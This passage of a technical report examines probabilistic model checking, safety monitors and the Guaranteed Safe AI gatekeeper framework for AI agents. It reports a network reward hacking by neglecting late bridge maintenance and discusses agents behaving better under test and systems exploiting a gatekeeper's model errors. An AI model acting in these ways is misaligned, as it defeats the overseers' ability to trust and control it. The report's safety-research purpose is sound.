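The researchers proved in Isabelle, a proof assistant, that every certificate that passes the check gives a true bound, and they generated the checker from that proof. They also added certificates to Storm, and the checks exposed bugs in their own code. Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates because of rounding errors. Rounding lower limits down and upper limits up removed many of these failures.

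Storm solved and certified 396 of 447 test problems using the two best methods. Producing a certificate typically made exact calculations up to twice as slow and interval iteration 1.5 to 4 times as slow. Storm usually finished within a minute on models with up to 100,000 states but usually timed out on those with more than 10 million. The verified checker usually needed less than 30 seconds for a model with a million states.

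The proof doesn't cover the code that turns a PRISM program into a list of states, or the code that reads the files. A mistake in either could produce a correct certificate for the wrong model. An auditor could reduce this risk by building the list with two independent tools and comparing the results.

### Confidence from sampling

Statistical model checking needs only the ability to run the program. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that some distributions are easy to sample but, under standard assumptions, hard to calculate, so sampling may be the only practical method for some systems. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, statistical model checking works particularly well when the system has no choices left unspecified and the question covers a limited time.

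With sampling, only 299 independent runs without a failure are needed to support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 1%. For estimating a probability, Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which needs at most 9,701 runs to get within 0.01 of any probability at 95% confidence. The Okamoto bound, which many tools use, needs almost twice as many.

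The 95% describes the testing procedure, and selective reporting can easily undermine it. A system that fails in exactly 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing. If its developer can repeat the test ten times and submit the best result, that chance rises to about 40%. Repeated attempts don't weaken a guaranteed bound, because a valid proof can't establish a false claim.

Many tools cause a similar problem by checking the interval after every run and stopping as soon as it is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues explain that this breaks the guarantee, because the runs that narrow the interval also tend to shift the estimate. Of the ten tools they surveyed that let the user set a desired precision, only two used a sound method by default.

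Averages are riskier to estimate than probabilities because one rare run can dominate them. In an example from the same paper, one run in a thousand returns 1,000 and the rest return 0, so the average is 1. With 500 runs, the standard 95% interval contained the true average only 39% of the time. In most of the other cases, the rare run never appeared, so the interval contained only zero.

If the reward has a known maximum, sound methods exist, but they can require many runs. Suppose a robot can cause at most 10 units of damage in each of 100 steps, so the total is at most 1,000. To estimate the average damage to within 1 unit at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages, requires about 1.8 million runs. If the robot can run indefinitely, there may be no maximum. For that case, Budde and colleagues give a sound lower limit on the average, calculated by replacing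 the largest results with zero (about 1.4% of them, for 10,000 runs) before averaging. An auditor can use it to show, with 95% confidence, that a robot causes at least a certain amount of damage on average. The method gives no upper limit, because a disaster too rare to appear in the sample could raise the true average by any amount.

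## Whether the audited program is the agent that runs

Certificates protect an auditor from errors in a tool, but not from differences between the audited program and the agent that runs. The agent may plan with too few samples to match the program's exact semantics. It may choose actions with a neural network, or plan with a world model that a language model wrote and nobody has fully checked. The program may also be only an outsider's description of how the agent tends to behave.

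### Planners that work from samples

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut along the top of a staircase. Arriving early is worth 1, but one trip in a hundred ends in a fall, which is worth −1,000. The shortcut has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01, while the long way round has a utility of 0. An exact tool will correctly report that an agent that maximises expected utility never takes the shortcut.

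The deployed robot estimates the shortcut's value by simulating it 100 times and averaging the results, instead of calculating it exactly. There is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that no simulation contains a fall, in which case the estimate is 1 and the robot takes the shortcut. It therefore falls on 0.37% of its trips. If it makes one trip a day and runs new simulations each time, it has a 74% chance of falling at least once within a year, compared with zero according to the audit.

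About 1,375 simulations would reduce the chance of missing the fall to one in a million. Real planners often use far fewer. The game-playing agents in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) run 200 to 600 simulations per move. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which uses most of its simulations on the moves that look best so far. Even when a move gets many simulations, a disaster that takes several moves to unfold may appear in only a few of them or none.

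The best remedy is to audit the planner together with the world model. In the staircase example, the number of simulated falls is itself random, so an auditor can write a program that draws this number, compares the estimated values, picks an action and then draws the real result. An exact tool will return the correct 0.37% for this program. A tree search makes thousands of interdependent random choices, usually too many for an exact tool. The auditor then has to run the real planner many times, preferably in situations where the exact analysis has found a rare disaster. Designers can also avoid the problem by removing the sampling, as was done in the office robots mentioned earlier, which ran a model checker as part of their control software.

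### Neural networks that choose actions

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that checks a trained neural network without looking inside it, so the network's size and design don't matter. The user describes the environment as an MDP in PRISM's language. COOL-MC queries the network for its action in the starting state and adds only the states to which that action can lead. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The result is a Markov chain, because the network fixes the action in every state, and Storm can compute its properties exactly.

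| Task | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 17 | 14 | Probability of falling into the water | 0.18 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | Probability of running out of fuel | 0 |
| James Bond (Atari) | 172,032 | 159,744 | Probability that the game ends within 15 steps | 0.23 |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | Average time to a collision | 470.7 |
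| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | Average time to a collision | failed |

The reduction in size varies a lot. The taxi's chain is 34 times smaller than its MDP, while the chain for collision avoidance has nearly as many states as its MDP but only a quarter of the transitions. Having fewer transitions was enough for Storm to solve the 10 × 10 version on a laptop that ran out of memory on the full MDP. Building that chain took 52 minutes, and checking it took less than four.

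Gross (2026) used *COOL-MC* to check a network that plans the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years. The network earns a reward for every year in which all the bridges stand, minus the cost of repairs. The Markov chain under its policy has 27,856 states, compared with 156,579 for the full MDP. The probability that a bridge fails is 3.55%, although the best policy would bring it to zero. Gross then fed the network false dates, so that every year looked like one of the last four, and the failure probability rose to 7.5%. The network had learned to do too little maintenance near the end, because a collapse after year 20 does not reduce its reward. Gross calls this a form of reward hacking and notes that training curves and average rewards would not have revealed it. The model's decay rates are largely artificial, so 3.55% is not an estimate for real bridges, but the network's neglect of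 maintenance near the end could appear in other environments too.

A policy can also be optimal in the model for the wrong reasons. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, analysed a network that chooses drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The MDP was built from about 17,000 patient records, and the network achieves the highest possible survival probability in that MDP. Yet it relies mainly on earlier doses rather than on how the patient's condition is changing. Gross suspects that this reliance could fail outside the training data, a risk that can't be detected from the exact survival probability.

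Language models can also be policies. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, tested five small ones by describing each state in a prompt and translating the answer into an action. On the frozen lake, where the player has to cross slippery ice to reach a goal, four of the models fall into the water with probability at least 0.96. The fifth, a Mistral model, never falls in, but it never reaches the goal either. Its chain has four states and ten transitions, exactly what results from always answering "up" and sliding back and forth along the top edge.

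Today's models are far better than these, but the method's limits remain. The agent must have no memory, and the researchers had to fix the random seed so that the same prompt always gave the same answer. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) had already handled networks that choose at random, but only where the software exposes the probabilities. Every state also needs its own query. At one second per query, a chain with a million states would take nearly 12 days. An agent that remembers its past needs a separate state for every possible history, and with ten possible observations per step, 20 steps give 10^20 histories. The result also depends on the wording of the prompt and on the default action for answers the software can't interpret. If either changes in deployment, the auditor has to build a new chain.

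Some researchers apply model checking to the text a language model generates. They treat generation as a Markov chain in which each state is the text so far and the transition probabilities are the model's probabilities for the next word or part of a word. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) describes such chains in PRISM's language. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) keeps the chains manageable by dropping unlikely continuations and proves a bound on the resulting error. But if the dropped continuations have a total probability of 1%, an event that never occurs in the remaining chain could still have a probability of up to 1%, so an auditor looking for rare disasters needs a much tighter bound.

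Networks that interpret sensor data are harder to include than networks that choose actions. COOL-MC needs discrete states, and nobody can list every possible camera image with its probability. A practical alternative is to model the network by its measured error rate, as `flip 0.9` does for the cleaning robot's sensor. The calculation is then exact for that program, but the program may leave out how the errors are related. Suppose a network mistakes a dirty floor for a clean one in 10% of test images, and the robot stops only after two "clean" readings. With two independent flips, the probability of two mistakes in a row is 1%. If all the errors come from certain stains that the network misreads every time, the probability is 10%.

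When a network is too complicated to check, a small program called a shield can restrict it by replacing any forbidden action with a safe one. The sepsis network was trained with a shield. An auditor can calculate the worst case over all policies that the shield permits. For the battery-powered robot, a shield that forbids scrubbing on a low battery lowers the worst-case probability of a flat battery from 25% to 9.1%. This limit holds for any network or language model that controls the robot through the shield, including later versions, if the model of the robot and its battery is accurate.

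### World models written by language models

Some agents plan with a world model that a language model has written in ordinary code. Auditors can read the beliefs behind such an agent's plans, and the code they analyze is the code the planner uses. *Code World Model* (2026) describes WorldCoder, an early system of this kind, in which a language model writes a Python program and refines it by interacting with the environment.

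*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) extended the approach to games with chance and hidden cards. The language model receives a game's rules and records of some random play, then writes functions for the legal moves, the next state, the observations and the rewards. Every recorded move becomes a test, and the model corrects its code until the code passes all the tests or the model runs out of attempts. A tree search then uses the code to plan moves. In nine of ten games, this agent did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading language model at the time, which chose its moves directly.

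A single large program gets harder to write as the environment becomes more complicated, so *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combines hundreds of small ones. Each describes one regularity, such as that a player who touches a skull dies. To predict a quantity, *PoE-World* raises each program's probabilities to a power (the program's weight, fitted to the data), multiplies them across programs and rescales the products to sum to 1. For example, a program with weight 1 might give a speed of −2 probability 0.9 and a speed of 0 probability 0.1, because the action is "left". Another, with weight 2, might give the reverse because there is a wall. The products are 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 for a speed of −2 and 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081 for a speed of 0, so after rescaling the player stands still with probability 0.9.

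From demonstrations of fewer than 1,000 frames, the system can build world models of more than 4,000 lines for Atari games. With such a model, the agent collected a key in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a notoriously difficult game, while an agent with WorldCoder scored nothing. In *Pong*, it lost by 12 points on average, compared with 17 for WorldCoder and almost 21 for random play. The models depend on an object detector that Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adjust by hand for each game. An auditor can easily read each small program, but the combined effect of hundreds of weighted programs is hard to follow. The predictions can also depend on the entire history, so a model checker may have no finite list of states to check.

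Some developers call such programs "verified" in a much weaker sense than the one used in model checking. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) accept a program if it has the right form and runs on a set of test cases without breaking any declared invariant. A second language model may also review it. On three small worlds with known rules, the accepted programs predicted all 24 runs of 20 steps without a mistake. But when a weaker language model wrote the code, every program passed, though none was correct in every branch.

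A model can score perfectly on its test and still lack a rule that affects play. Aguilar Martín used a board game with a piece-counting tiebreak that decides 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A model without this rule scored 100% on its test and was right in at least 98% of the states that the planner visited. An agent that planned with it still won only 40% of its games against an opponent with the true rules, whereas an equally matched agent would have won about half. The probability that the tiebreak decides none of N random test games is (1 − 0.025)^N, the same formula as for the robot's simulated falls. It is 60% for 20 games and 8% for 100.

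More examples didn't solve the problem. The language models translated the rules they were given into code but never worked out the missing rule. Completing the description and testing the model in the situations that a good planner seeks out helps more. In another game, which Aguilar Martín built for the purpose, a faulty function for inferring hidden information passed all 8,156 checks but then lost every game it was used in. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with one played by a trusted planner exposed the fault.

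The system of Lehrach and colleagues has a related weakness. Its function for guessing hidden information has to produce states that fit the observations, but it doesn't have to produce them in the right proportions. If the cleaning robot's sensor reads "clean", the room could be clean or dirty. A function that picked each possibility half the time would pass the tests, although the correct probabilities are about 97% for clean and 3% for dirty. An agent that planned with these guesses would act as if its sensor gave no information, and an exact analysis based on the correct posterior would mispredict its actions.

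*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, lists formal verification as an advantage of writing them in code. But nobody appears to have published an exact probabilistic analysis of a world model that a language model wrote. One obstacle is that these models are usually in Python, which PRISM, Dice and Caesar can't read. *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for translating Python programs into specifications for a model checker. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), language models write planning programs together with Lean proofs that the programs are correct, but the researchers supply the world model.

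AI systems that can prove major theorems in Lean should soon be able to translate a few thousand lines of Python, if they can't already. It is harder to get a correct statement of the rules to compare the code with. Board games have one, but researchers disagree about whether anyone can write a good enough one for the physical world.

### Models learned by watching an agent

An auditor who has no program can build one from the agent's behaviour. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this to predict unsafe behaviour. In its main example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of these facts is a state of a Markov chain. ProbGuard counts how often the agent moves from one state to another as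 it performs tasks, and turns the counts into probabilities. In 31 of the 184 cases where the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off, it turned the stove on, which gives a probability of 16.8%.

A transition that never occurred in the recordings may still be possible, so ProbGuard normally adds one to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible. If a state has three possible transitions and 184 recorded visits, a transition that never occurred gets a probability of 1/187, or about 0.5%.

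While the agent runs, ProbGuard uses PRISM to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If this falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested both responses on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o mini as the agent's language model:

| Response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
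| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop the agent below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Warn the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The warning seems the best compromise, but one run in seven is still unsafe with it. In a driving simulator, ProbGuard predicted every violation in the test scenarios, in one case almost 39 seconds in advance. That lead time required a threshold of 0.7, at which the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms, and its longest lead time was about 16 seconds.

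ProbGuard's statistical guarantee covers error from limited data. With enough recordings, the calculated probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence, so a calculated risk of 2% could mean a true risk of 12%. This guarantee would require between 530 and about 100,000 recordings for each household task, and a weaker version would require between 185 and 1,016 for each driving scenario. Wang and colleagues used 30 for each, and state that they were testing the monitor's usefulness rather than certifying it. The experiments support ProbGuard as a practical alarm but don't bound the risk.

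The guarantee also assumes that the agent's next step depends only on its current state in the chain. Suppose that half the time somebody has asked the robot to fetch a parcel, which makes it leave the kitchen with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1. If the expert's list of facts doesn't include the request, ProbGuard learns a probability of 0.5 for both cases. That is far too low when the robot has a parcel to fetch, and more recordings would only bring the estimate closer to 0.5. Adding the missing fact fixes the problem, but the auditor has to know which fact is missing, and each added fact can double the number of states.

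Wang and colleagues collect all recordings before deployment and leave updates during operation to future work. If a developer replaces the language model, or users start to give different tasks, the chain no longer describes the agent that runs. The chain is also wrong if the agent can tell a test from real use and behaves better in tests. In each case, the monitor keeps producing probabilities without any sign that they are out of date. An auditor can look for such a shift by comparing new counts with the learned probabilities. If a transition with a learned probability of 1% occurs five times in 100 visits, chance is an unlikely explanation, since the probability of five or more is about 0.3%. But a tenfold rise in the probability of a disaster, from one in a million to one in 100,000, would go unnoticed for a very long time.

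### Agents with no utility function to inspect

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system in which a language model selects and orders tool calls, subtasks or robot actions. The leading agents of 2026 work this way. Software gives the model a task, the model writes out its next tool call, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. The loop contains no utility function and no separate program that holds the model's knowledge of the world. Developers use numerical rewards to shape the network during training, but the finished agent doesn't consult them when it acts, and it may have learned to pursue something else. Instructions in the prompt influence the agent but don't define a quantity that it maximises.

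An auditor therefore can't compute the maximum expected utility of such an agent, or the margin between its best and second-best actions. The software around the language model is easier to analyse. If a payment tool rejects any amount above €100 and allows five payments a day, the agent can spend at most €500 a day through it, whatever the model writes. This limit holds for every policy, so the auditor doesn't need to know the agent's goals.

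Such limits are harder to set for a whole task. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formal safety guarantees for an agent's complete plan. Even writing down the requirements is error-prone. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. In a study of agents that use tools to handle transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This result comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues rate most of the field's evidence as very uncertain, but it illustrates why checking actions one at a time isn't enough. A worst-case calculation over whole runs would catch those other routes if the model included them.

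## Proposals to certify AI systems against a world model

Some researchers want the developers of powerful AI systems to model each system's surroundings as well as its software, and to prove before deployment that the system is safe in that model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a general framework for such proofs. Its co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and several specialists in formal verification.

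They argue that AI systems capable of serious damage should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that developers should have to show that their systems meet them. They think testing alone isn't enough, since testers spent months on ChatGPT and users still got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Politicians have also started to ask for outside checks. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in regulation, though this could also mean inspections and tests.

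### A model, a specification and a verifier

The framework has three components. The world model describes what happens after each action. Here it is the auditor's model, which may be quite different from the AI system's own beliefs. The safety specification gives each policy π in each world model m a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates or bounds this score and supplies evidence that others can check.

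For the cleaning robot at the start of this report, the specification could require the room to end up clean with probability at least 0.75. Cleaning has a probability of 0.8 and passes, while covering the sensor has a probability of 0 and fails. If the specification instead required a "clean" reading with probability at least 0.9, the verifier would still produce correct proofs, but it would reject cleaning (0.74) and certify covering the sensor (0.95).

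Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide:

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law; 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
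| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: human judges; 2: plain language interpreted by a black-box AI | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic with neural networks for hard concepts; 5: AI-written parts that people have audited | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything humans might want |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: nothing quantitative; 1–5: increasingly thorough tests | 6–7: sampling that would eventually cover every input; 8: the same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered | 9: a proved bound on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof that people can read |

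Strong guarantees require a verifier at Level 8 or above. Storm's certified bounds are at Level 9, and the short invariant for the packet protocol is probably at Level 10. The €500 daily spending limit in the last section resembles a Level 5 world model, since it holds however the world behaves, as long as the payment software works. Dalrymple and colleagues expect hand-written world models to reach Level 4 or 5, but this doesn't fit their definitions, which put a PRISM model that engineers have checked at Level 3 until somebody derives it from physics.

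Probabilistic programs are one of the main candidates for the world model, because they can combine readable code, uncertainty and learned parts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write them, which would produce a world model at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the code. For self-driving cars, they propose programs in Scenic, a probabilistic language for describing traffic scenarios.

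The framework also allows for Knightian uncertainty, or uncertainty without known probabilities, by letting a world model return a set of distributions instead of a single one. If the auditor knows only that cleaning works with probability between 0.7 and 0.9, the robot's guaranteed score is 0.7. Human behaviour needs this treatment most, because a model that predicted people accurately would itself be a general AI, and probably unreadable. The world model can instead list what a person might do, and the verifier must check every possibility. Once the robot's policy is fixed, only the people's choices remain open, so the model is an ordinary MDP and a `Pmax` query returns the worst case. Finding the best policy against the worst behaviour is harder, because the model becomes a two-player game.

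### Checking a plan instead of a mind

Under this framework, no one needs to understand the AI system. The system proposes an action, a plan or a controller, and a gatekeeper allows the proposal only if the verifier approves it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with chess, whose rules are much simpler than any policy for playing it well. Researchers could also try to extract a readable policy from a neural network and verify that directly, but the policy may be far more complicated than the world it acts in.

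A certificate for a plan does not establish what the system would do without the gatekeeper. The risks of separate plans also add up. Suppose a gatekeeper approves one plan a minute, each with a proved risk of at most one in a million. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the bound on the total risk for the year is about 53%. Keeping that total below 1% would require a bound of about one in 50 million for each plan.

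The AI system can also search for plans that exploit mistakes in the model, such as covering the sensor. Suppose the gatekeeper wrongly approves one plan in 10,000. That may be tolerable if the system submits the first plan it finds. But if the system compares a million plans and submits the one with the highest reward, the gatekeeper would wrongly approve about a hundred of them, and the submitted plan could easily be one of those.

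### Bengio's plan to learn the world model

Hand-written models are unlikely to be enough for open-ended environments. Bengio has proposed training a neural network to sample theories of the world in proportion to their posterior probability given the data. Dalrymple and colleagues describe his plan as one way to build a world model. Each theory can be a causal model. The auditor judges a proposed action by all the plausible theories together, not just the most likely one.

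Suppose an action causes harm with probability 0.1% under one theory and 30% under another, and the second theory has a posterior probability of 5%. The average risk is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.3, or about 1.6%. An auditor who used only the more probable theory would report 0.1%, about a sixteenth of the average, while an auditor who wanted an upper limit that held under both theories would have to report 30%.

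Exact inference can compute this sum over two theories but not over all of them. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10^18 different causal diagrams, not counting the different probabilities that could be assigned to each. Bengio's network approximates the posterior and should get closer to it with more training. Another approach represents each theory as a probabilistic program and revises a population of programs as data arrive.

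Either method can miss a theory that matters. Even a perfect sampler that draws 50 theories misses the dangerous one in the example 8% of the time (0.95^50), and a badly trained network might never produce it. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the framework, acknowledges in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that such an estimate can't be trusted at any given moment, although it becomes more trustworthy with more computation. It ranks at Level 6 or 7 on the verifier scale, below what Dalrymple and colleagues consider a strong guarantee.

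### Safeguarded AI

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has been trying to turn these ideas into working tools since mid-2024, when it started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme, with Dalrymple as director. The original plan was to build a gatekeeper, show that it worked in safety-critical industries, and so persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only with a gatekeeper. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams would work on applications.

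The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the required abilities. The money went to an open-source toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs.

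In 2026, ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of physical applications in favour of cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which proved wrong. Ammann, who had by then taken over as director, adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan of May 2026, that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA later awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. The programme ends in late 2027.

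The shift to cybersecurity makes the world model much easier to build. For a piece of software, it can consist of the permitted inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. It doesn't have to predict people, weather or markets. But success in cybersecurity would then be little evidence for the programme's original claim, that an AI system can run part of a power grid or a clinical trial under a proved limit on risk.

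Some of the theoretical work remains closer to that claim. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active projects on stochastic modelling and on certificates for systems that run over time. The revised plan also proposes neural certificates, in which a neural network learns mathematical evidence that a controller is safe, and a small trusted program checks that evidence.

ARIA's showcase for physical applications is a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes, but ARIA's description gives neither the size of a model nor a proved bound. The clearest recent result concerns ordinary software. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* reports that a team used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and prove that compressing and then decompressing any file returns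 the original data. The guarantee involves no probabilities and nothing outside the computer.

Gross's analysis of the bridge-maintenance network is a more complete example of the framework, with a world model, a specification (no bridge fails within 20 years) and a verifier that computed the probability of failure exactly. However, it was not part of the programme and used largely artificial decay rates.

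### Whether anyone can model the world

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules on which to base proofs, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Researchers don't know the function of about 40% of human RNA, and he considers guarantees about a molecule's effects on the body far beyond the state of the art.

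Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, replied in the discussion of Dickson's essay that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have formal models based on them. Other participants objected that engineers use different approximations for each problem and usually fit them to experiments. One estimated that supercomputers could simulate about two protons or neutrons from the basic equations, while an oxygen nucleus has 16. Even if Omohundro is right about the laws, a Level 4 model of a kitchen seems out of reach.

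Ammann's better reply is that the model has to be true but doesn't have to be exact. If a model establishes only that the temperature stays below 50 degrees, that is enough to prove that a part with a melting point of 60 degrees won't melt, without knowing the exact temperature or the complete starting conditions. She gives the example of a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation. Its designers modeled the complicated contact between ball and rubber as three springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. But she admits that nobody has proved a limit on the error from that simplification.

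A cautious model is more useful for some kinds of harm than for others. Suppose a robot moves at up to 1 metre per second and can stop within half a second, and the model assumes only that people move at no more than 2 metres per second. During braking, the robot covers at most 0.5 metres and a person at most 1 metre. If the robot starts to brake whenever somebody comes within 1.5 metres, it will always have stopped before they touch, so the model supports a useful guarantee without predicting what anybody will do.

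There is no comparable speed limit for the effect of a sentence on its reader. One commenter on Ammann's essay asked how anybody could construct a cautious model of human psychology, and this seems to be the hardest case for the framework. If the model allows that a reader might do anything after reading a message, the worst case includes every disaster a person can cause, so the gatekeeper has to block every message. If the model rules out some reactions, somebody has to justify excluding them, and a persuasive AI system might produce exactly those reactions.

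Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans only if sufficiently accurate models of the world were possible. But this doesn't show that a gatekeeper could have an accurate enough model, because the model would have to be right about every plan the gatekeeper approves, while an attacker needs only one plan that usually works. The accurate model might also exist only inside the AI system, in a form that nobody can read.

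### Whether anyone can define harm

Even with a perfect world model, certification requires a definition of what the system must not do. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler substitute, such as a list of banned topics, may match human judgement most of the time but fail once a capable system looks for ways around it.

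In the discussion of Dickson's essay, a programmer gave an example with no vague words in it. A proof can show that a program never overflows its memory. It is much harder to prove that the program will never trigger an undiscovered bug in somebody else's database server through a series of innocent requests. That proof would need the code of every system the program might contact and a description of every way to damage those systems.

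Advocates have mostly replied by choosing narrower properties. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. Carmakers can define a collision even though nobody can define what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image. Such properties could be very valuable, but a system that satisfies all of them could still do damage that they don't cover.

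Another option, included in Ammann's plan, is a specification that limits the probability of harm relative to what would have happened without the action. If 2% of visitors to a building trip anyway, even an idle robot fails an absolute limit of 1%, while a relative limit counts only the accidents that the robot adds. The auditor then needs a world model that is right about what happens both with the action and without it, although only one of these will occur.

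Theorists have also looked for limits that apply to any specification. Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and proves that no system can be at once safe, trusted and always at least as capable as humans. A gatekeeper that sometimes answers "unknown" lacks the last property, so it doesn't conflict with the theorem. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports that even simple forms of self-verification are NP-complete, which makes them hard in the worst case but not necessarily in practice.

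### Whether a proof about a model is worth having

Dickson's third objection is that a proof about a model guarantees nothing about the world. He points out that engineers verified the Perseverance Mars lander's software, but didn't prove that the lander would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge.

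Dickson also accuses the advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who later joined ARIA's programme team, replied that the framework lets a specification limit the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to account for uncertainty about the model itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

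To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, the per-step error probability ε has to be about one in 100,000. Showing this by observation, at 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 independent steps without an error, under the same conditions as in deployment. The proof therefore still requires testing, but of the model instead of the AI system, which is an improvement if many systems can share the model.

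Advocates also defend the approach by proposing to keep checking the model while the system runs. If the model predicts that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees and a sensor reads 51, a backup controller takes over. This monitoring is useful even when the system has a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model's assumptions and the monitor tests them. A critic of Ammann's essay called monitoring pointless in that case. Hard limits are the easiest predictions to monitor because one reliable reading can disprove them.

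Ammann describes a way to combine monitoring with short proofs. The system has an advanced controller and a simpler baseline controller that can always return it to safety from certain states. The verifier only has to show that the next two steps or so will leave the system in one of those states. For the battery-powered robot, it would check that the robot will still have enough charge to reach its dock, rather than verify a month of cleaning. This answers Dickson's complaint that proofs would cover only short periods, but only for systems that can return to a safe state, which rules out agents whose actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or leaking a password.

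Verification is becoming easier, which strengthens the case for trying to certify AI systems against a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues expect developers to reuse models and specifications, so that each new AI system takes less work to verify than the last. AI systems can now write the proofs. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

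### Demands and results

Household robots are one of the applications that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. A house with 30 movable objects, each in one of 16 places, needs 120 Boolean variables and has about 10^36 states, even without people or a floor plan. The exact and bounding tools are far from this scale:

| | What the ambitious audits need | What the tools have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 120 Booleans for the objects in one house | The equivalent of 34 Booleans for Bluetooth, with very regular structure |
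| Horizon | Months or years of continuous operation | No limit for small models; a fixed number of steps for Rubicon and Tessa |
| Unknown probabilities | People, markets and attackers as sets of possible behaviours | Open choices in MDPs; interval probabilities in a board game with 22,469 states |
| Continuous quantities | Positions, speeds and temperatures that affect one another | Exact answers for restricted programs; guaranteed bounds for a few random values |

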